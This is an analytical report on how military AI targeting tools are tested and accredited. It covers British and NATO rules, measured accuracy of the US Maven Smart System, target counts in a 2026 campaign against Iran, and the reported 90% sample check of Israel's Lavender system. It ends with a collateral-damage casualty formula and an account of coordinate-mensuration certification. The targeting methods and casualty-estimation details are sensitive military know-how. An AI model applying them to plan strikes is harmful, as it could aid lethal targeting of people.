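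In June 2026, the UK government set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces. According to the government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". In the same announcement, the government promised to deploy AI responsibly, so the exemptions may cover only spending and paperwork. They would matter much more if they covered the directive's approvals or independent verification, because one of the taskforce's first jobs is to deliver AI that processes intelligence for operational decisions.

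Two newer arrangements could produce better evidence. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* (2026) reported that the ministry's Defence AI Centre opened an AI Model Arena in March 2026. If the arena compares rival models on the same tasks, as its name suggests, it could give buyers figures that don't come from the vendors. The centre doesn't seem to have published any. In August, Britain gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its military AI, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), which calls for mandatory testing. Battlefield images of launchers that the enemy had tried to hide would be very valuable for tests if the ministry withheld some of them from the developers.

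### NATO's certification standard

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, a forum for member states, began developing an AI certification standard on 7 February 2023. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. The standard was to include quality controls and help companies and institutions ensure that new AI and data projects comply with international law and NATO's values.

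The board missed the deadline, and in November 2024 the British directive described the standard as still in development. NATO does not appear to have published it by October 2026, though it may have finished a version for internal use. Without a public text, outsiders cannot establish what a certificate would cover, who would issue it or whether a company could certify itself.

NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. One of them, reliability, commits NATO to testing and assurance within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, "including through established NATO and/or national certification procedures". A member state's own tests may therefore be enough. This avoids repeating expensive work, but the strictness of the tests can then depend on which country ran them.

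| | British directive | NATO certification standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, for ministry staff, but teams may adapt requirements they can't meet | No published standard to apply |
| Who judges? | The project and its organisation, or senior officials and ministers for higher risks | Not publicly settled |
| What do they judge? | The AI within the wider system, including its users | Unknown, though NATO's principles call for testing within particular uses |
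| Are results public? | A summary of progress on governance, but no test results | None |

The British approach covers more of the system than the NGA's accreditation of models. But the NGA acts as a separate accreditor for models that companies submit, while in Britain the organisation that wants to use a lower-risk system does much of the assessment itself.

### Maven Smart System at NATO's headquarters

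NATO completed its purchase of Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a notice from NCIA, the alliance's communications agency. The purchase took six months from when NATO set out its requirements and was one of the fastest in the alliance's history. Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* reported that Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, was to begin using the system within 30 days of the April announcement.

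There is no public evidence that NATO applied its certification standard to Maven. The board was still writing the standard in November 2024, when the purchase was already under way, so it may not have been ready to use. NATO may have tested the software in some other way, or relied on American tests, but it has not published any results.

American tests would only partly help NATO, because it bought a customised version of the system and its staff come from many countries, with different training and access to intelligence. According to DefenseScoop, the system also includes large language models, which the Pentagon's manual does not cover. NATO would also need test results from its own terrain, such as the forests of the Baltic states.

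JSP 936 requires a senior officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before Britain uses it, and to have a statement of ethical assurance for it. But NATO, not Britain, bought this system, and it is unclear whether these requirements apply when a British officer at NATO headquarters uses it on the alliance's behalf.

Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's Norfolk command in Virginia, told Janes (2026) that NATO was introducing the system in all its operational headquarters. The command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had it by March 2026, and Norfolk was to receive it in April or May.

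NATO's exercises offer a practical way to test Maven. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs some of them from Norway, trained selected staff on the software in August 2025 in order to use it in its exercises. When real vehicles take part, the organisers know where each one is, so they could count how many the software and its users identify correctly and how many they mistake for something else. They could also record who objected to an identification and whether that person was right. Vehicles in an exercise are probably easier to find than an enemy's, because their crews have less reason to hide, so the results would tend to overstate how well the system works in war.

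## Measured accuracy in Project Maven

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps also produced the best-known public figures on the accuracy of a fielded targeting system. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in the corps's evaluations, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks.

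### The 60% and 84% figures

Both figures are old, but in 2026 War on the Rocks still called them the most recent public test data. It noted that nobody outside the programme could say whether the gap had since closed, widened or reversed.

The 2024 gap between the analysts and the model was probably real. Even if the corps tested each on only 50 objects, chance alone would produce a difference of 24 percentage points less than once in 100 tests. It is much harder to know what the scores measured, because "correctly identified" can have several meanings. The scores could be recall or precision, or the testers may have pointed out each object and asked only for its type. In that case the score would depend heavily on the number of types listed, since a random guess is right half the time if the only choices are "tank" and "lorry" but only about one time in 30 if there are 30 types.

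War on the Rocks does not give the scoring rule, the kinds of object or the time that the analysts had for each image.

If the 60% figure is recall, a commander would also need the false alarm rate. In the sparse region, with 5 launchers per 1,000 image tiles, a detector with 60% recall finds 3 of them. If it flags 0.1% of the empty tiles, analysts also see about one false alarm. If it flags 5%, they see about 50. A unit might welcome the detector at the lower false alarm rate and switch it off at the higher one, even though recall is 60% in both cases.

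The mix of objects matters as well. Here is an invented test with 200 lorries parked in the open and 100 camouflaged launchers:

| Share identified correctly | Lorries in the open | Camouflaged launchers | All 300 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Analysts | 90% | 72% | 84% |

The overall scores match the published ones. The model is nearly as good as the analysts at finding lorries but very poor at finding launchers. In a theatre with nine launchers for every lorry, its overall score would fall to 26%.

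The analysts' 84% is also an average, so a few of them could be no more accurate than the model they are supposed to check.

### An analyst and the model together

The two percentages also don't give the accuracy of an analyst who uses the model, which is how the corps works in practice. Suppose that in images of 100 objects the model finds 60, and that an analyst working alone would find 84. The result for the pair depends on whether they miss the same objects, and on whether the analyst looks at anything besides the model's detections:

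| How the analyst works | Objects found if misses are unrelated | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews only the model's detections | 50 | 44 to 60 |
| Searches every image and accepts all the model's correct detections | 94 | 84 to 100 |

The same model could therefore make an analyst much worse or somewhat better, depending largely on whether the analyst has time to search outside the boxes. The calculation assumes that the model's output doesn't sway the analyst's judgement, but research on automation bias gives reason to doubt this.

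Comparing analysts and the model on the same images understates the model's usefulness, however, because analysts never see most images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. If analysts can examine only a tenth of the images and find 84% of the objects in them, they will find about 8 of every 100 objects overall, while a model that scans all the images finds 60. This is the best argument for using a detector that is less accurate than a person, as long as checking its false alarms doesn't take up the time it saves.

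### Accuracy in other places and years

Other published figures vary widely. A week after Maven's first combat trials began in December 2017, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book about Maven by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that special operators in Somalia initially found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

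These accounts can be consistent, because a model can have a recall of 80% and a precision below 50%, as the launcher detector does when launchers are scarce. Such a model may still be useful. During one American raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Location seems to matter more than the year. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. The algorithms also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow, for which the review gives no percentage, and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A test with three images from Afghanistan for every one from the Philippines would average 60%, which is 10 points too low for Afghanistan and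 30 points too high for the Philippines.

The models have probably improved since 2024. The developers worked with the corps in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise, and sometimes had several vendors build models for the same task so that the corps could compare them. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it for a wider range of conditions. MORSE Corporation tested the software continuously during these cycles.

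Probasco explains that General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps at the time, judged the team mainly by how efficient targeting became. This gave the developers freedom to change direction. It also rewarded speed, and a faster process can look like progress even if the share of wrong identifications stays the same.

### Twenty people and 1,000 decisions an hour

Probasco says the corps's 20-person targeting cell matched the performance of the far larger Iraq-war cell, but she does not define "performance" or report how often either cell was wrong. The corps achieved its result in exercises, while the older cell worked in a real war. The figure of 20 excludes engineers from Palantir and other companies who worked alongside the soldiers. The saving in staff is probably still very large, but calling the corps's cell "100 times as efficient" would be an overstatement.

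Army leaders wanted firing units, which carry out the strikes, to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, where a decision can be to choose a target or to dismiss it. Later accounts changed the claim. In August 2024, Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* linked it to small teams. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reported, citing The Register, that Vice Admiral Whitworth had told a Palantir conference that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Generating recommendations is much easier than making decisions, because software can produce them before anyone has considered them.

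If the original goal applied to the cell of 20, its members would have 72,000 seconds between them in an hour, or 72 seconds for each of 1,000 decisions. This figure is an illustration, not a measured review time, and it assumes that all 20 people do nothing but decide and that one person handles each case. If two people had to examine every target, each would have 36 seconds. If only 5 of the 20 reviewed targets, each decision would get 18 seconds.

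Seventy-two seconds is enough time to reject a box drawn around a rock, but very little to assess a possible launcher under netting, when the analyst may want to look at last week's images and ask whether anyone has intercepted a call from the site. A sensible cell would spend a few seconds on each easy case and save its time for the hard ones. That works only if its members can tell which cases are hard, which is difficult with a good decoy because it looks like an easy case.

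At 1,000 decisions an hour, 99% accuracy would still mean 10 mistakes an hour, and 84% accuracy would mean 160. Some of these mistakes would be decisions to dismiss a real target. The 84% figure is the analysts' score in 2024, which may have measured something quite different from a decision to strike.

Little is public about how long reviewers take. C4ISRNet reported in 2024 that the corps could complete a "target pass" in under a minute, but this probably refers to handing a target from one unit to another rather than judging what it is. According to Kraus, an officer described to Manson rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson argues that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding, according to GZERO Media (2026). The officer's remark shows that quick acceptance happens, but not how common it is or how many of the accepted detections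 were wrong.

The corps's support for Ukraine might have supplied better evidence. From 2022, the corps used Maven to help find "points of interest" that it passed to Ukrainian forces, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. It has not published a record of what the Ukrainians found at each location. If it kept one, it could calculate how often the identifications were right in snow or smoke, or when the enemy used camouflage.

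### Who runs Maven and who tests it

Project Maven began under the Pentagon's top intelligence official. The Biden administration split it up in 2022, though Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported that Congress was holding up the transfer. According to CSIS, after the split the NGA produced the computer vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text-based functions.

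On 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that oversight of Maven pass from the NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days and that the Army handle future contracts with Palantir, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. Feinberg also wanted Maven to become a programme of record, with its own stable place in the budget, by the end of September. This could help with testing, since the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI applies to systems bought through its acquisition process.

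It is unclear whether the vision models moved too. Reuters described a transfer of "Maven", the name of the whole programme, but CSIS described a transfer of Maven Smart System, which displays the models' detections alongside much other data. The NGA was still inviting companies to submit vision models for accreditation that summer, so it seems to have kept at least some of this work.

The Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* notes that the office kept its programmes unchanged and retained its leader, Cameron Stanley, who had once run Project Maven. His experience there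 should help him understand the models' weaknesses, but it may also make him less impartial when judging the models.

Eleven days later, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed Maven Smart System. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the office's website now listed only Stanley and his deputy. An anonymous source said Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer programme director, a post to which she had reportedly been appointed by August. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

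No public source seems to name the people who now test Maven's vision models. MORSE Corporation may still test them, or the NGA or staff of the renamed office may do so. War on the Rocks reported that the office's responsible-AI team had in practice taken on the job of assuring the Pentagon's AI, but lost staff soon after it began to build clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026. It also reported that the Pentagon relied on vendors' benchmarks and had no independent way to measure whether Maven had caught up with human analysts.

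The division of responsibility makes this gap easy to overlook. The NGA may produce a model, the Super Intelligence Office oversees the software that displays its detections, and the Army manages the contract. A contractor operates the software, according to a Marine Corps message quoted in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The analysts belong to the commands. Each organisation could test its own part and be satisfied with it without anyone measuring how often the resulting target nominations are wrong.

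Maven Smart System has also spread far beyond one corps. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October. Many of these users probably track supplies or plan movements and never review a target. But those who do review targets may have less practice than the analysts who scored 84%, and a test of the 18th Airborne Corps can't show how well they would do.

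### Targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the United States' campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Officials and journalists have instead published many counts of targets, which don't all measure the same thing.

War on the Rocks says Central Command generated the roughly 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours with Maven and its chatbot, Claude. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Washington Post, reported that the software suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But other accounts give almost the same number for targets that American forces struck. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. CSIS wrote that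 Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day, ten times what was possible before.

Judging the human review requires distinguishing the targets Maven generated from those American forces struck. If Maven proposed 3,000 targets and reviewers rejected 2,000, the review clearly had an effect. If it proposed 1,000 and American forces struck all of them, either the proposals were excellent or the review was weak. None of these accounts gives the number of proposed targets that reviewers rejected.

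Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds per target, but reviews could have taken longer because many people worked at once. Staff had also probably prepared folders on many fixed sites, such as headquarters and air bases, before the war began.

The daily pace then fell, and after three weeks it had settled at 300 to 500 targets, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor reported. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calculated that the United States and Israel together hit more than twice as many targets in the first four days as Israel hit in a typical four days early in its war in Gaza.

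According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 with them. The higher figure is about 208 an hour, roughly a fifth of the Army's goal. The faster processing also depends on the earlier steps being correct. A language model can rank thousands of detections in moments, but if a vision model has mislabelled a fuel tanker as a launcher, the ranking may move that mistake to the top of the list.

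People with a stake in the system have praised its role. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicted the campaign would be remembered as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a more careful statement from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that AI cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Neither man gave an error rate for the software or for the people who made those decisions.

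If 1% of the 13,000 targets were not what the attackers believed, 130 strikes would have been mistaken, and at 5% the number would be 650. The true share is unknown, though the struck sites included a school in Minab. The Pentagon could estimate it, because Maven Smart System can store damage assessments after a strike. An independent team could take a random sample of targets and compare the description in each nomination with later evidence from sources other than the original images.

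## The sample check behind Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that the army had checked a sample of names from an AI system called Lavender, found about 90% of them right, and approved the system for wide use in the war in Gaza. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants. If the officers are right, the check was in effect an accreditation, because an intelligence body tested a model and the army then accepted it for a particular purpose. For the 2026 strikes on Iran, the public has counts of targets but not even a reported error rate.

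### What the officers described

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported the accounts of six officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. It was published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call.

Lavender looks for people, unlike the launcher detector, which looks for objects in images. According to the officers, it analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Anyone who scores above a threshold the army sets becomes a potential target.

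The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method "positive-unlabeled learning" in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with him and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock. The model learns from a few confirmed militants and rates everyone else by how closely they resemble those militants. The training data contain no confirmed civilians, so developers cannot use them to count false alarms directly. An unlabelled man who resembles a militant may be a civilian or a militant nobody has identified yet, and someone has to investigate him to find out.

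The officers said that intelligence staff ran the check about two weeks into the war. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a reprint of most of Abraham's article, reports that staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it was 90% accurate in identifying an affiliation with Hamas. Until then, the army had used Lavender's lists only as an aid. Afterwards, officers were to treat its decisions essentially as orders, without having to examine the intelligence behind them. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior.

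The army had earlier reserved strikes on private homes for senior commanders, and officers built a separate case against each commander. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing regardless of rank. Its analysts could not research tens of thousands of people individually.

The reported approval lacks much of what the Pentagon requires in an accreditation record. The officers described the system's use, the sample and a known error rate, but not the model version, the threshold at the time of the check or the minimum acceptable score. If the army had not decided beforehand that 90% was enough, people under pressure to produce targets could have persuaded themselves to accept 80%.

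### The Israeli military's account

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the Guardian that it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. On 7 April, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information (UPI, 2024).

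The IDF (2024) published a fuller explanation that June and updated it in October 2026. It describes three separate human decisions. A trained analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The commander must assess the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians for each strike, and may not approve strikes by category. Nobody may treat a person as a target solely because he is in Lavender's database. The military says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, and that such tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

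The military and the officers disagree more about what officers did than about the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal comparison of their accounts, observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The military mostly explains what its procedures require, while the officers describe how they say they worked in the autumn of 2023. Officers can ignore a genuine procedure in wartime, but these six may have seen only part of a large organisation.

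The claim that the military does not try to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a lecture one of its officers gave in 2023. "Colonel Yoav", who led the data science and AI centre of the intelligence unit 8200, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. His system may have been a different or earlier tool than Lavender, since it was first used in 2021 and Abraham says the army developed Lavender for the current war. But it worked much as the officers say Lavender does.

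The military did not mention a sample check or give an error rate in either of its explanations, so the 90% figure depends on the officers' testimony. Ynetnews repeated the figure from the Guardian, whose account probably draws on the same officers.

### What the 90% measures

Staff sampled people whom Lavender had marked, so the 90% measures precision. A random sample of the system's actual output has an advantage over a test set rich in targets, because the sample reflects how rare militants are in the population. But it could not measure recall, because it included no one Lavender had left unmarked.

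The officers did not give an exact sample size. If staff checked 300 names and found 270 right, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. With 800 names and the same share right, it would be about 2.1 points. Either would be precise enough for most purposes if the sample was random and the staff judged each name correctly.

At 90% precision, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 wrong ones, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 given the margin of error for a sample of 300. These figures estimate errors on the list, not the number of people the army attacked. They assume that the army used the same threshold and definition for the list as for the sample.

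Those 3,700 people would be only about one in 600 of Gaza's residents who weren't militants. If Lavender instead marked one in 200, it would wrongly mark about 11,300 people, and its precision would fall to about 75% even if it found just as many real militants.

One of the officers, whom Abraham calls B., said he trusted the statistical approach more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The comparison is reasonable, since angry or exhausted analysts also make mistakes, but he gave no error rate for the old process. The number of wrong names also depends on the length of the list. If analysts had been wrong about 20% of 50 senior commanders, they would have listed 10 people wrongly, while a 10% error rate across Lavender's 37,000 names would produce 3,700 errors.

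Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. Marking the wrong person could therefore also kill the family living with them, and an accrediting official who counted only wrong names would leave out those deaths.

### Who decided which names were right

The judgments of the staff who checked the sample served as its ground truth, and it is unclear what evidence they had. B. said that the army didn't know who the junior operatives were, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. A checker could presumably confirm a well-known commander from an existing file, but for a young man with no file, the checker may have had little beyond the phone records and contacts that had led Lavender to mark him. If so, agreement between the checker and the model was weak evidence that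 either was right.

It would also help to know whether the checkers were aware that Lavender had marked everyone in the sample. A fairer test would have included people with low ratings and hidden all the ratings from the checkers.

Some cases must have been hard to settle. In a hypothetical sample of 300, staff might confirm 240 people as militants, clear 27 and remain unsure about 33. Leaving out the unsure cases would give an accuracy of about 90%, while counting them as errors would give 80%. The published accounts do not explain which rule the staff used, or whether they had an "unsure" category.

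The phrase "affiliation with Hamas" is also ambiguous. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a clerk or police officer could be affiliated with it without fighting. The military's own statement of the law is narrower. It permits attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who directly participate in hostilities. One officer asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, counted as an operative.

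A source who had worked with the data science team said that Lavender's training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. He objected to using the term "Hamas operative" so loosely because it trained the model to look for civilian patterns of communication. If the checkers used the same definition, they would have counted it as correct when Lavender marked a civil defence worker, and the check would have missed this fault.

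### Lower thresholds after the approval

B. said commanders constantly pressed his team for more targets. He told Abraham that on days when nobody had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the system's total peaked at 37,000 and changed all the time, depending on where the army "set the bar" for a Hamas operative.

Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so precision normally falls. These invented figures start from a list that is 90% right:

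| Minimum rating | Names on the list | Militants | Others | Precision of the whole list | Precision among the names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15,000 | 13,500 | 1,500 | 90% | – |
| 80 | 25,000 | 20,500 | 4,500 | 82% | 70% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 26,500 | 10,500 | 72% | 50% |

The last column matters most on the days B. described. If the army has already attacked the people with the highest ratings, its new targets come from the names it has just added. In the bottom row, half of those names would be wrong, although 72% of the whole list would still be right. A check at the original threshold would not reveal either figure.

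The size of the list also limits how accurate it can be. The IDF says Hamas has "tens of thousands" of militants, and Islamic Jihad has its own. If the two groups had 30,000 between them, a list of 37,000 people could be at most 81% right, and only if it included every one of them. If they had 40,000, the list could be 90% right, but Lavender would have had to find 83% of them.

The score also depends on how the army defines an operative. According to B., the army at times used a broader definition, and the machine then flagged civil defence workers and police officers. A new check under that definition might still give a score of 90%, because those people would count as correct identifications. An outsider would need to know the definition used in each check to compare their scores.

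An accreditor could have dealt with both problems by approving Lavender for one threshold and one definition, and requiring a new sample to be checked before either changed. Checking another 300 names might have taken staff several days, during which the army would have had fewer targets. The officers described pressure for targets, so the army may have been unwilling to wait.

### The people who were marked by mistake

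The officers described recurring kinds of mistakes. Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, whose communication resembled that of militants. It also marked militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using an operative's former phone. One officer said that it had marked some minors because it did not require a person to be over 17.

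An average over the whole sample can hide such a pattern. Suppose 15 of 300 sampled people had been marked because of a second-hand phone, and 9 of the 15 were not militants. The error rate in this group would be 60%, compared with about 7% for everyone else, yet the system would still be right about 90% of the whole sample. With only 15 people in the group, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 36% to 80%, so staff would have to sample more people with second-hand phones to measure the rate properly.

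The sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but the army located them partly through their phones, which other people might be carrying. B. said the army commonly made the mistake of bombing a son, an older brother or a stranger at home after an operative had given that person his phone. If 90% of the names were right and 90% of the phones were still with their owners, only about 81% of the people located would be the intended militants, assuming the two kinds of error were unrelated. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Lavender and three other Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

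### The claim of 20 seconds per person

The officers said that, after the approval, the only human check on a suspected junior militant's identity was to confirm that the person was male, which an officer could usually tell from the voice. The armed groups had no women, so the army assumed that Lavender was wrong if it marked a woman.

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. He felt that he had "zero added value as a human" apart from stamping his approval. A separate examination of the expected harm to civilians followed. These figures are B.'s recollection, and nobody has published timings for him or his colleagues. At 20 seconds each, 60 checks would take only 20 minutes. His checks were therefore probably short more because of what the army asked him to check than because of the number of names, although he may have had other duties.

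Checking that a target is male catches only the women Lavender has marked by mistake. A policeman or a militant's brother marked by mistake would still pass. If Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women, the check leaves 90 mistakes among 990 men, and the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

The IDF's rules would require much more than this. An analyst would have to examine the intelligence independently, and a second officer would have to approve the result. In a statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the military said that tools of this kind had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". That could be true where analysts used Lavender to find files and then read them carefully. To support the claim, the military would need to show how often analysts were wrong with and without the tools, and whether they did the required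 reading. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Washington Post also found that senior Israeli officers had debated whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny.

If the military dropped the fuller review, it also lost a source of evidence about Lavender's accuracy. Analysts who read the intelligence behind each name would have noticed if they began rejecting 20% of names instead of 10%, a change that officers who checked only for a man's voice would have missed.

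### Later testimony and disputes

Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor. It premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026 and draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence insiders, according to Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). They are not 24 new witnesses to the sample check. The directors explain in Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026) that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, and many of the interviewees also talk about other matters, such as the burning of homes.

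The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports that one interviewee gave Lavender a 15% margin of error and said it attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. Chance alone would not easily explain the difference from 10%, because the 95% interval for a sample of 300 ends at about 13%. The interviewee may have meant another period, threshold or definition, or may have misremembered. The phone numbers can't be compared directly with the 37,000 people, since one person may use several.

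The Times of Israel criticised the film for not verifying its claims independently, for rarely describing its speakers' roles, and for subtitles that made some statements more definite than they were. The filmmakers also did not ask the military to respond before release. An opinion piece in The Jewish Chronicle, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers, who assess targets but do not make the final decision to strike. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some had worked in operations and final authorisation. This dispute matters more for responsibility than for Lavender's accuracy. A commander who weighs the expected harm to civilians may have no reason to reconsider who the target is.

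The original six officers also don't entirely agree. One of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war. The army reportedly approved Lavender's wide use at about the end of that period, so if he is right, the approval may have affected few strikes. Another said that the army added tens of thousands of people marked by Lavender to its tracking systems a few weeks later, when its brigades entered Gaza. Records of the approval and of later strikes could settle the disagreement.

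*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems. No independent inquiry appears to have examined the sample. The military could release the sample's size, the threshold and the definition of a militant without naming anyone sampled or revealing how it gathers intelligence.

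## The accuracy of the people who check AI output

The officers who put Lavender's accuracy at 90% did not say how many of its mistakes the 20-second human checks caught. The American military does test people individually for two other targeting jobs: measuring a target's coordinates and estimating how many civilians a strike might harm. An analyst must have the right certificate to do either job in an operation.

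### The certificate for measuring coordinates

A guided bomb flies to the coordinates that staff give it, so a measuring error of 30 metres can send it into the house next door. Analysts find the coordinates by measuring a point in images taken from known positions and angles, a skill called mensuration. They also have to get the height right, because a bomb coming down at 45 degrees will land about 10 metres away from a target that the analyst has placed 10 metres too high.

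Instruction 3505.01 governs precise point mensuration, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff list of directives dates its edition E to August 2022. Only certified people may do this work under the instruction, and nobody can waive that requirement, according to MOS Roadmap's *0245*, a description of the Marine Corps job. Marines take an initial course, train on the job, and then train further to maintain their proficiency. A team sponsored by the NGA certifies both the analysts and the offices where they work. Analysts must keep their certification current, and an older edition of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Coordinate Mensuration Certification and Program Accreditation* (2009), already required individuals to keep demonstrating their proficiency.

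An analyst's skill at measuring coordinates is easy to test. An examiner can choose a road junction that surveyors have already located, ask the analyst to measure its coordinates, and record the error in metres. Testing several points measures the analyst's accuracy better than testing one. If the errors are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 28 metres, the average is 8 metres, even though four of the five are 4 metres or less. An examiner who set a limit only for the average might miss the 28-metre error, which is the one most likely to lead to a strike on the wrong building.

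The certificate covers only location, so a certified analyst could measure a fuel tanker's position to within a metre after a colleague had mistaken it for a launcher. But the NGA, which accredits AI models, has a part in the scheme and so already has experience of certifying individuals for a related task.

### The exams for estimating civilian harm

Before many strikes, an analyst estimates how far the weapon's effects will reach and which civilians or civilian buildings lie within that distance. The method has five levels, each more detailed than the last, and the fifth produces an estimate of casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an edition they have since replaced, gives the formula for each affected building:

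casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose a strike would affect 40,000 square feet of an office block that holds 5 people per 1,000 square feet in the daytime, or 200 people in total. The casualty factor is 0.25 if only the outer ring of the weapon's effects reaches the building, which gives an estimate of 50 casualties, but it is normally 1 if part of the building lies in the inner ring, which gives 200. The analyst repeats the calculation for night and for special occasions, since the office may be empty at midnight.

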